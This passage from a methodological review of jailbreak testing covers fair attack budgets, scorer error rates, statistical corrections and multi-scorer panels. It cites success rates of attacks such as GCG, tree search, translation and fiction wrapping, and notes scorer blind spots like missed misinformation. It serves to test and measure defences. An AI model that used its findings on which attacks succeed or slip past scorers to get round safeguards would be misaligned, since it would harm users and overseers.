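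The sampling settings should match too, and so should the length of the responses, or at least of the part the scorer reads. He et al. let reasoning models write up to 3,072 tokens (word fragments) and other models 1,024, because reasoning uses up part of the allowance. For both kinds of model, they gave the scorer at most the first 1,024 tokens of the visible answer.

The baseline should be the unmodified requests, resent under the same settings and as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also reporting a single-attempt baseline. The difference between the two baselines is the gain from repetition, and the difference between the attack and the resent baseline is what the attack adds. At temperature zero, resending adds almost nothing, so random changes to the wording are a more useful comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest them as a stronger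 baseline in any case.

A table of success rates should list calls to helper models in their own column, because attacks with the same limit on calls to the tested model can use very different numbers of helper calls. In a separate test on five models, He and colleagues allowed at most 20 calls to the tested model per request. The tree search succeeded on 39.2% of requests on average and used about 50 helper calls on each. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 57.0% with about 19 helper calls, and eight fixed templates succeeded on 43.4% with none.

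Finally, the tester should keep the result for each request, because the same overall rates can come from very different evidence. Suppose that in one run of the extended example, the first attack breaks 18 of the 100 requests and the second breaks 10. If the second attack's 10 are all among the first attack's 18, the attacks differ on eight requests, and all eight favour the first. If the two sets don't overlap at all, the attacks differ on 28 requests, which split 18 to 10. If the attacks were equally strong, each request on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 0 would then occur 0.8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur 18% of the time. Comparing the same records with the resent baseline also shows which requests the attack broke that repetition alone did not.

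### When attacks learn

Comparing results at equal numbers of responses is easiest to defend when every attempt is independent. Many attacks instead use each refusal to improve the next prompt. This is fair, since a real attacker can read refusals too, and counting responses credits an attack for learning quickly. But the order of attempts matters for these attacks, so the tester has to take the first N. Drawing N stored attempts at random, which works for independent attempts, would mix early, clumsy prompts with late, refined ones.

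Even the success rate over the first N calls can understate how well such an attack would do if it were limited to N calls. An attack configured for 100 calls may use the first few to explore, while the same attack limited to five might start with the most promising prompt. He's group took its five-call rates from searches configured for much longer runs, so the tree search might have led by more if it had been tuned for five calls.

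Other attacks learn from one request and apply the lesson to the next. He et al. count these warm-up responses toward the budget so that attacks don't benefit from uncounted practice. The number of warm-up calls per request still depends on the size of the test. If an attack uses 2,000 calls to learn general strategies, that is 20 calls per request in a test of 100 requests but only 0.2 in a test of 10,000. Testers can avoid this arbitrary effect by reporting the warm-up calls as a separate total.

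### When cost is the fairer unit

Chu and colleagues tried to give each attack the same number of "steps", but found that the attacks defined a step differently. For GCG it was a round of optimisation, while for the tree search it was a query to the tested model. They defined a step as one change to the prompt and allowed 50, but gave GCG and another gradient-based attack 500 steps as those attacks define them. They say this makes the performance and efficiency of those two comparable to the rest, which is an awkward basis for a budget in a study that ranks attacks by performance.

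Ehghaghi and colleagues propose comparing attacks by the computation they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The idea comes from cryptography, where analysts rate a system by the work needed to break it. One pass of a model over a text takes about 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations. The tester adds up the operations for all passes through the tested model, any helper model and the scorer.

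Counting operations can distinguish attacks that have identical success rates. Against a base model with eight billion parameters, all three attacks in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues succeeded on every request within ten steps. To reach a 50% success rate, GCG needed an average of 59 trillion operations per request, the attack with a helper model needed 11 trillion, and a set of fixed templates needed 9 trillion. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four kinds of attack by computation and also found prompt-based attacks more efficient than optimisation.

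GCG had the larger computation budget in the 392-to-1 comparison, even though Huang's method had far more responses. In the version of GCG that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, each step tests 128 candidate strings and takes about as much computation as 131 passes over a short prompt. At their typical text lengths, 500 such steps would take roughly 40 to 110 times as much computation as generating 392 responses. Scoring 392 of GCG's strings would make the number of responses equal but wouldn't reduce the difference in computation.

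But measuring computation has problems too. Outsiders usually cannot calculate it for a commercial model, because they do not know the model's size. It also makes larger models look more robust than they are, since each response from a larger model takes more operations even if the model refuses no more often. GCG needed twenty times as much computation to reach 50% on the largest Qwen2.5 model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested as on the smallest, but the largest model is also about fifteen times the size, so much of the increase comes from running a bigger model. The count can also leave out work done in advance. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the example of a list of ready-made jailbreaks, which would register as using no computation, however much went into finding them.

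The better unit depends on what the assumed attacker would run out of first. Someone attacking a commercial model faces message limits and a possible ban, so it makes sense to budget by responses, and He and colleagues choose them partly for this reason. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can query it without limit, so the constraint is computing time or money. Responses are a poor measure of that attacker's effort, especially for an attack like GCG, which does most of its computation between responses. Neither unit includes the hours a person spends writing a good template, which may be the largest part of the effort in attacks that otherwise seem to need the least.

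## Measuring and correcting a scorer's mistakes

Matching the budgets gives two attacks the same number of chances to succeed, but the scorer can still mistake a failure for a success on each attempt, and those mistakes add up. The scorer in the 100-request example correctly flags 90% of real successes (its TPR) and wrongly flags 1% of failures (its FPR). Even at these rates, the measured success rate with 50 attempts per request is almost three times the true one.

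### From one response to fifty

Let a be the true single-attempt success rate. A flagged response is either a real success that the scorer caught or a failure that it misjudged. Real successes make up a share a of all responses, and failures make up 1 − a, so

reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In the example, a is 1%, and the reported rate is 0.90% + 0.99%, or 1.89%. More than half of the flagged responses are false positives, because failures outnumber successes by 99 to 1. The misses lower the rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

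Whether false positives or misses matter more depends on a, the attack's true success rate on single attempts. The two errors cancel when a equals FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 9.1% for this scorer. The scorer overstates the success rate when a is below that point and understates it when a is above, because misses then outnumber false positives. For example, if an attack truly worked on 60% of single attempts, the scorer would report 54.4%.

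*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) treats its success rates as lower bounds for this reason. When two safety experts labelled 270 of its responses, they found the scorer had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 10. But roughly 195 of the 270 were harmful, so the scorer had far more chances to miss a harmful response than to flag a harmless one. These counts give a TPR of about 87% and an FPR of about 13%. (The paper's "false positive rate" of 3.7% is a share of all 270 responses.) With those error rates, the break-even point is near 50%. The reported rate is therefore too low for the sample as a whole, but it would be too high for any model or prompt style whose true rate is well under half.

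Repetition makes false positives much more damaging. If all N attempts on a request fail, the chance that the scorer flags at least one of them is

1 − (1 − FPR)^N

Nguyen and colleagues point out that with a false positive rate of 1% and 50 attempts, an attack that never works could still have a reported success rate of about 39.5%.

In the 100-request example, the scorer wrongly flags 39.5% of the 80 unbreakable requests at least once over 50 attempts, or 31.6 requests on average. On a breakable request, each attempt has a 4.5% chance of a real success that the scorer catches and a 0.95% chance of a false positive, for a total of 5.45%. Over 50 attempts, the scorer flags 93.9% of the 20 breakable requests at least once, which adds another 18.8 on average. The reported ASR@50 is therefore 50.4%, compared with a true rate of 18.5%.

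| Scorer's FPR (TPR 90%) | False success in 50 failed attempts | Reported ASR@1 (true: 1.0%) | Reported ASR@50 (true: 18.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 18.0% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 36.2% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 1.9% | 50.4% |
| 1.5% | 53.0% | 2.4% | 61.5% |

A change of half a percentage point in the FPR, which few validation studies could detect, moves the reported ASR@50 by 11 to 14 points. At the 10,000 attempts that Hughes and colleagues allowed, even an FPR of 0.01% would give an unbreakable request a 63% chance of being counted as broken, so their hand review of every flagged response was necessary.

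Misses matter less as the number of attempts grows, as the row with no false positives shows, because a breakable request has an average of 2.5 real successes in 50 attempts and the scorer has to catch only one. A very low TPR still lowers the reported ASR@50, which would be about 7% with a TPR of 17% and no false positives.

### How often real scorers err

An FPR of 1% is somewhat optimistic. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight scorers on the same 1,040 responses from GCG attacks on two Llama chat models. One researcher had labelled every response under a criterion fixed in advance and found 48 successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four scorers on 596 responses from the *HarmBench* validation set, each labelled by majority vote of three people. The error rates below are derived from figures in the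 two papers.

| Scorer | Study | TPR | FPR | False success in 50 failed attempts, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | Wan and colleagues | 81% | 0.8% | 33% |
| List of refusal phrases | Wan and colleagues | 85% | 2.7% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Wan and colleagues | 27% | 4.5% | 90% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | Wan and colleagues | 56% | 0.6% | 26% |
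| *HarmBench* classifier | Gao | 97% | 16% | almost 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a short rubric | Gao | 17% | 0.9% | 37% |

The *HarmBench* classifier, a model trained to apply that benchmark's criteria, appears strict in one study and lenient in the other. The two studies used different labelling criteria and very different sets of responses. In Wan and colleagues' tests, over 95% of responses were failures, and all eight scorers labelled 918 of the 1,040 as failures. In Gao's set, 45% were successes, and the failures probably included more near misses.

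Gao's four scorers would have given success rates of 3%, 8%, 36% and 53% on the same responses, compared with 45% based on human labels. The three lowest rates came from small general-purpose models. Gao did not tune the instructions for these models, so they might have caught more of the harmful responses with better instructions.

A third comparison gives little reason to expect a low FPR from better-designed scorers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published scorers on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 responses. The best scorer, JADES, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and grades the response on each. Its FPR was 5.8% on the larger set and 3.9% on the smaller. At those rates, a scorer grading 50 independent failures would mark at least one as a success 95% and 86% of the time, respectively.

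But the smaller set excludes refusals, which are the easiest failures to recognise. If nine in ten failures were plain refusals that the scorer never mistook for successes, an FPR of 3.9% on the rest would mean 0.39% overall, and the 86% would fall to 18%. The larger set includes refusals but counts partial successes as successes, so its FPR reflects a fairly lenient definition of success. Each set came from a team that had also proposed one of the six scorers, though JADES did best even on the set its own team didn't build.

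Mu's results also show why accuracy is a poor summary when successes are rare. In the smaller set, 73 of the 330 responses were successes. The scorer from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, labeled 85.5% of the set correctly, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successes.

These 50-attempt figures assume that the scorer's errors are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose the scorer in the example wrongly flags 10% of failures on a tenth of the requests and none on the rest, which still gives a 1% FPR. The chance of at least one false success in 50 failures, averaged over requests, would then be about 10% instead of 39.5%. Real errors do seem to cluster. In the study by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, of which 32 looked like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The service read the response without the request,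 and apparently flagged some refusals because they mentioned a bomb.

Misses also cluster, and when they do, repeating an attempt does not make the scorer more likely to record a success. The same service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. If fifty attempts to get a fake news story all succeeded, the service could miss every one.

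### Disagreement about what counts

Two scorers can disagree because one has made a mistake or because they apply different criteria. Any correction therefore requires first choosing a criterion for correct labels, because TPR and FPR are undefined without one.

The widest gap between scorers in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues was for attacks that translate the request into a language with little online text. Across 150 combinations of request and model, these attacks had a 96.0% success rate when the scorer only looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answer was. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contain neither a refusal phrase nor any help, so the 96.0% is mostly error under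 any reasonable criterion.

In the experiment that re-sent unmodified requests to Llama 2, scoring with the refusal-phrase list gave a success rate of 100%, while the other scorers and the check by hand gave rates of 42% to 80%. Some of the responses without refusal phrases were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

The trained classifier is not consistently more lenient than the language model. For the attack that wraps a request in layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the language model found 56. Switching scorers can therefore change how attacks rank against each other as well as raise or lower all their rates, so a tester who picks the scorer after seeing the results has a lot of influence over the reported rates and ranking.

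Some disagreements between scorers can't be settled without a stated criterion. In the study by Wan and colleagues, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two scorers flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Results can also depend on a numerical cutoff. With one scorer that rated harm from 1 to 5, the jailbreak success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted. Of 76 red-teaming papers the team reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness, and only five developed their own definition.

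Commercially relevant tools such as vulnerability scanners have the same problem. These programs run many attacks on a model and report a success rate for each category. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rescore about 23,000 responses from Garak, a popular scanner. The new scores differed from those of Garak's built-in scorers, most of which are simple rules, on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

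Erez's team checked the scorers against a third model, whose labels had matched a person's on 93% of 200 responses. Across the 22 categories, the built-in scorers agreed with this reference model on 72% of responses and the language-model scorer on 89%, but agreement varied widely by category. On requests to write malware, the built-in scorers agreed with the reference 21% of the time, compared with 95% for the language-model scorer. The built-in scorers did better on attempts to extract memorised text, with 88% agreement compared with 79%.

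### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 6,642 human labels, the largest set in this literature. It tested five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 *HarmBench* requests, and people rated responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A response rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, whether or not its instructions would have worked.

People rated only responses that an automatic scorer had flagged. Of these, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless, making them false positives. The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts fit its statement that higher ratings were rarer on the 1-to-5 scale.

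The researchers then gave the labelled responses to four other scorers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, those scorers were right only slightly more often than chance. This result is weaker than it sounds because the subset leaves out every response that the selecting scorer had judged harmless, including most of the plain refusals that any scorer labels easily. Its harmless half consists entirely of responses that the selecting scorer had wrongly judged harmful. The *HarmBench* classifier correctly labelled about 90% of Gao's responses and about 45% to 58% of the audit's responses to unmodified requests, depending on the model. The selection probably accounts for much of the gap.

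For the same reason, the audit cannot supply an FPR or a TPR for the scorer that chose the responses. Both require labels on the responses that scorer rejected. The audit does measure the scorer's precision, and its researchers correct each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the scorer's precision on that attack.

In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N, the random-changes attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. A large drop makes sense with so many attempts, but its exact size is less certain because the success rate counts requests while the precision counts responses. A request with several flagged responses is more likely to have produced a real jailbreak than a request with one, which is a reason to collect several flagged responses per request.

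In the 100-request example, this shortcut overestimates the success rate. The scorer flags 94.5 responses on average, of which 45 are real successes, so its precision is 47.6%. Multiplying the reported 50.4% by 47.6% gives 24.0%, which is much closer to 18.5% than the raw figure but still too high. This happens because the real successes are concentrated on a few requests while the false positives are spread over many, so only about 36% of flagged requests are truly broken.

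A precision correction also doesn't account for successful jailbreaks that the scorer missed. It works well for Gao's classifier, lowering the reported success rate from 53% to 44% when the true rate is 45%. But it lowers the Qwen2.5-7B scorer's figure from 8.4% to 7.9%, when 8.4% was already far too low.

### Solving for the true rate

A tester who knows both error rates can do better by rearranging the formula for the reported rate:

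a = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes this correction from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For single attempts in the 100-request example, the correction gives (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 1%.

Applying the same error rates to the best-of-50 figure gives (50.4% − 1%) ÷ 89%, or 55.5%, which is further from 18.5% than the uncorrected rate. The formula subtracts one percentage point for false positives, which would be right if the scorer had judged only one response per request, but it judged up to 50.

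The correction should use the error rates of the whole procedure. A request with no real success in 50 attempts has a 39.5% chance of being counted as broken. For a request with at least one, the chance is 98.5%, because there are several real successes to detect and a false positive on another attempt also produces the correct result. Putting these rates into the formula gives (50.4% − 39.5%) ÷ (98.5% − 39.5%), or 18.5%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend more generally that validation cover the entire process of selecting and combining responses.

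The alternative is to correct the single-attempt rate before combining attempts. But putting the corrected rate of 1% into the formula for 50 attempts repeats the averaging mistake described earlier, because the corrected rate doesn't show which requests the successes belong to.

Having people check the flagged responses avoids both problems. In the example, they would read about 95 of the 5,000 responses and discard the false positives, leaving an ASR@50 of 18.0%. This is half a point too low because the scorer missed some real successes. Checking a random sample of unflagged responses can show whether the scorer misses more than that, especially for kinds of harm it handles badly.

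### How many labels a correction needs

In practice nobody knows the TPR and FPR in advance. The tester has to estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of responses that both people and the scorer have labelled. Small errors in these estimates matter a great deal when real successes are rare. Suppose the scorer in the example reports 1.89% on single attempts and the tester's estimate of the FPR is slightly off:

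| FPR that the tester assumes (truth: 1%) | Corrected single-attempt rate (truth: 1%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.55% |
| 1% | 1.00% |
| 1.5% | 0.44% |
| 2% | below zero |

Distinguishing an FPR of 0.5% from one of 1.5% takes many labels. If people label 500 responses as failures and the scorer flagged 5 of them as successes, the estimated FPR is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success could then be anywhere from 14% to 69%. Finding no false positives in 300 failures shows only that the FPR is probably below 1%.

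A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include this uncertainty as well as the ordinary sampling error in the test. Lee and colleagues give one based on the variance

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

where r is the reported rate among n scored responses, and the calibration sample contains m₀ failures and m₁ successes. They also adjust the estimates slightly for small samples. In 10,000 simulated studies at each of 21 true rates, their 95% intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did except at a few true rates.

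In the example with all 5,000 responses scored and a calibration sample of 500 failures and 100 successes, the interval for the single-attempt rate runs from 0 to 2.0%, which excludes few plausible rates. With 5,000 labelled failures instead of 500, it narrows to between 0.5% and 1.6%. Both intervals treat the 5,000 responses as independent, but the responses come from only 100 requests, so an interval meant to cover other requests would have to be wider.

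Most of the uncertainty here comes from the FPR, so most of the labelled responses should be failures. Under a rule from Lee and colleagues, the ratio would be about 16 failures for every success. But a tester can't tell which responses are failures before labelling them. Labelling only flagged responses, as the Coin Flip audit did, would make the scorer look much worse than it is. A tester who labels a larger share of the flagged responses therefore has to reweight the results to match the real proportions of flagged and unflagged responses.

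Measuring the error rates of the whole best-of-50 procedure is harder still. Suppose the tester finds 100 calibration requests with no real success in 50 attempts and checks how many the scorer counts as broken. The corrected ASR@50 in the example would then be uncertain by about 21 points either way, giving a range from zero to roughly 40%. The 50.4% includes so many false positives that subtracting them leaves a very imprecise estimate.

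Sometimes the scorer isn't worth using. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate the scorer with using them to label a random sample of responses directly. Even with unlimited automatic scoring, calibration works better only if the scorer is accurate enough and the true rate is not too close to 0 or 100%. None of the seven scorers they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, met that standard, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. In the 100-request example, labeling 600 random responses would give a standard error of 0.41 points for the single-attempt rate, compared with at least 0.47 points if the tester used those labels for calibration.

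Human labels also contain errors, and even a few can distort an FPR near 1%. Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator and declined to call the labels ground truth. If one in every hundred responses labelled "failure" is really a success, scoring those responses correctly can double the measured FPR from about 1% to 2%.

### Why error rates do not transfer

Calibrating once and reusing the error rates for every attack and model would save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the calibration sample contains a different share of successes from the test, as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same. Methods that rely on precision lack this advantage.

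A scorer's error rate often differs from one target model to another. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the *HarmBench* classifier detected 17 of 22 successes against Llama 2 (77%) but only 10 of 26 against Llama 3 (38%), even though the attack and the requests were the same. Most of the successes it missed on Llama 3 were misinformation.

The two models were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The classifier's rates were 4.4% and 1.9%. Correcting both figures with error rates pooled over the two models gives 6.9% and 2.4%, which widens the spurious gap from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

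Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case outside jailbreak testing. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

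The correction made things so much worse because of the difference TPR − FPR, which was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by this difference, so a smaller difference magnifies any error in the numerator. For Gao's Qwen2.5-7B scorer, where the difference is 0.165, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of about six points in the corrected rate. When TPR equals FPR, the scorer's verdicts provide no information and the formula divides by zero.

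Measuring the scorer's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence in Fiedler's biology test, but left an interval from Gemma being 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Another method, which did better, starts from the human-labelled success rate on each model's own responses and uses the automatic scores only to adjust it. The adjustment shrinks when the scorer is poor. This method put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which was the right direction but three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, with its interval, before relying on any corrected comparison.

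In jailbreak tests, calibration also has to account for the attack, because attacks change how responses look. Results from Nguyen and colleagues and the Garak categories suggest that a scorer checked on plain answers may fail on a translation, a coded reply or a story. Calibrating a scorer for five attacks on four models, with 500 labelled failures for each of the twenty combinations, would take 10,000 labels. That is about one and a half times as many as the Coin Flip audit collected, and each FPR would still be uncertain by about a percentage point.

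## Combining the verdicts of several scorers

Checking a scorer against thousands of human labels is expensive, so testers often add more scorers and combine their verdicts instead. The effect depends on the rule for combining them. In the 100-request example, where the true ASR@50 is 18.5%, adding a second scorer as good as the first raises the reported rate from 50.4% to 70.1% under one common rule and lowers it to 17.9% under another.

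### Rules for combining verdicts

The most lenient rule counts a response as a success if any scorer flags it, and the strictest requires every scorer to flag it. Majority votes and fixed quorums, such as the four-of-five rule in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, fall between the two. When scorers give ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, a tester may compare the highest rating with a cutoff. This is equivalent to the any-scorer rule, because the highest rating reaches the cutoff whenever at least one rating does.

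Each rule turns several scorers into one composite scorer with its own TPR and FPR. Suppose two scorers each catch 90% of real successes and flag 1% of failures, and their errors are independent. At least one flags a given failure with probability 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and both flag it with probability 0.01², or 0.01%. For a real success, the corresponding probabilities are 99% and 81%. The table shows the results of the same calculation as before for these rates and for three such scorers.

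| Rule | Composite FPR | Composite TPR | Reported ASR@50 (true: 18.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 1% | 90% | 50.4% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 99% | 70.1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 81% | 17.9% |
| Any of three | 2.97% | 99.9% | 81.9% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% | 19.6% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 72.9% | 16.9% |

The 17.9% is close to the truth partly because two errors offset each other. Of the 18.5 requests per 100 that are truly broken, requiring both scorers to agree misses about 1.0, and it adds about 0.4 false ones. If each scorer caught only 60% of real successes, the same rule would give 12.4%, and a tester with real data could not tell that this was too low.

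The scorers also have to agree about the same response. If a tester instead lists the requests that each scorer counts as broken and keeps those on both lists, an unbreakable request may be kept because one scorer wrongly flags the third attempt and the other the fortieth. Both scorers make at least one such mistake on 15.6% of the unbreakable requests, which raises the reported rate from 17.9% to 30.6%. A paper could describe either procedure as "both scorers must agree".

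One scorer can also select a single response per request for a second scorer to grade, as in the attack by Huang and colleagues that drew 392 responses. If the selecting scorer in the example picks one of its flagged responses at random, the reported rate is 14.3%. False successes almost disappear, because the grading scorer has only one chance per request to produce one. But the tester misses a real success whenever the selecting scorer picks a false positive instead or the grading scorer misjudges the selected response. Grading every flagged response would bring the rate back to 17.9%.

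### The family-wise error rate

Statisticians call the probability of at least one false positive in a set of decisions the family-wise error rate. Here the family is all the verdicts on one request. (A table that compares many attacks and models creates a larger family.) With m scorers and N attempts, a request that never truly succeeds receives mN verdicts. Under the any-scorer rule, if all the errors are independent, the earlier formula for one scorer becomes

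family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − FPR)^(mN)

Two scorers and 50 attempts produce 100 verdicts, so an FPR of 1% gives a family-wise error rate of 63.4%. At that rate, about 51 of the 80 unbreakable requests would be wrongly counted as jailbroken.

A simpler limit, the Bonferroni bound, holds whether or not the errors are independent:

family-wise error rate ≤ mN × FPR

It follows from the fact that the chance of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their chances. At an FPR of 1% the bound is 100%, which is useless, but for small error rates it is close to the exact answer. To keep false successes below 5% of the requests that never truly succeed, the tester needs an FPR of at most 5% ÷ 100, or 0.05% per verdict. Solving the independent formula for the FPR gives the Šidák correction, which allows slightly more:

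1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/100) = 0.0513%

Even with an FPR of 0.05%, the either-scorer rule reports 22.4% in the example, because about four unbreakable requests still count as broken.

Requiring both scorers to agree makes the target much easier to reach. Each request then has only 50 chances for a false success, so the pair can meet the target with a joint FPR as high as 0.1%. Two independent scorers have that joint rate if each has an FPR of about 3.2%.

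These corrections come from hypothesis testing, where they work because every test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. An analyst who wants a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05% can require a p-value below 0.0005. A scorer's verdict has no p-value, and a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any known chance of error. Raising the cutoff to 5 may lower the FPR, but measuring by how much requires labelled failures. Confirming an FPR below 0.05% would take about 6,000 of them with no false positives. A stricter cutoff would probably also miss more real successes.

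The other difficulty is that scorers can share errors. If two scorers always make the same mistakes, accepting either verdict or requiring both to agree produces as many false successes as using one scorer. Assuming that their errors are independent therefore overstates false successes when either verdict is enough, and greatly understates them when both must agree, because the error rates are multiplied.

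### When scorers make the same mistakes

Let ρ be the correlation between two scorers' errors on failed responses. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the scorers always err together. When both scorers have the same FPR, the probability that they flag the same failure is

FPR² + ρ × FPR × (1 − FPR)

With an FPR of 1%, a correlation of 0.5 raises this probability about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.51%. In the next table, the scorers' false positives and misses both have this correlation, but errors on different attempts are independent.

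| Correlation between the scorers' errors | Failures that both flag | Reported ASR@50 when both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 17.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.21% | 25.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 50.4% |

Scorers' errors can be highly correlated, even when the scorers are models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on a general set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60 and average accuracy was only 71%. With ties counted as wrong, a majority vote of the three was right on 68% of the safety comparisons, so voting did no better than picking one of the models at random.

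A common summary of such correlations is the effective number of votes. For k scorers with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate logically, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more scorers with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

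All nine models agreed on 319 of Kohli's 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent scorers of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. This was partly because many items were hard for people too, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Using scorers from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

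Neither study measured scorers on jailbreak responses, so their correlations cannot be used directly in the table above. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did test scorers on jailbreak responses and found the same kind of failure. On some requests, its four scorers were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. When three scorers misjudged a response, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time, although the scorers were right slightly more than half the time overall. If their errors had been independent, the fourth scorer's accuracy would not have depended on whether the other three were wrong. However, as described earlier, the audit's responses were harder than average.

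### A panel of five

Franco's panel shows how much the quorum matters in a real jailbreak test. Its five scorers, each from a different company, judged 6,840 responses that a search scorer had already flagged.

| Scorer | Share of flagged responses it called harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% |

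Any two of the first four scorers agreed on 81% to 89% of responses, while Gemini agreed with each of them on only 53% to 59%. These percentages don't show which scorer was right, and Franco did not have people check the verdicts at scale. Gemini may have missed many harmful responses, or the others may all have tended to count harmless ones as harmful.

Franco kept every scorer's verdict, so the success rates can be recalculated under each quorum. The next table covers the two attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models, with 15,652 attempts per model.

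| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (used for the main results) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Requiring five votes instead of one cuts the rate by a factor of 7.6 for Opus 4.8 but only 2.4 for Fable 5.1. As a result, Opus 4.8 looks like the weakest of the three models when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does when three or more are needed. Fable 5 has the lowest rate however many votes are required.

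The ratio between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 grows from 2.2 with one vote to 5.0 with all five. Franco takes this as a sign that the difference reflects truly harmful responses and not scorer noise. That may be right, but the last row depends heavily on Gemini, which rejected four fifths of the responses it scored. The ratio would also grow if Gemini were less strict about the way Fable 5.1 writes. Earlier examples showed that scorers' error rates vary between target models.

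Gemini's strictness also makes the four-of-five rule harder to meet, because a response that Gemini rejects needs the votes of all four other scorers. The panel confirmed 3,217 responses across the whole study, but Gemini called only about 1,370 harmful, so more than half of the confirmed responses passed without its vote. A very lenient scorer distorts a panel too. One scorer in an earlier three-member version of Franco's panel confirmed 99% to 100% of flagged responses. With a scorer like that, a two-of-three majority almost always needs only one vote from the other two.

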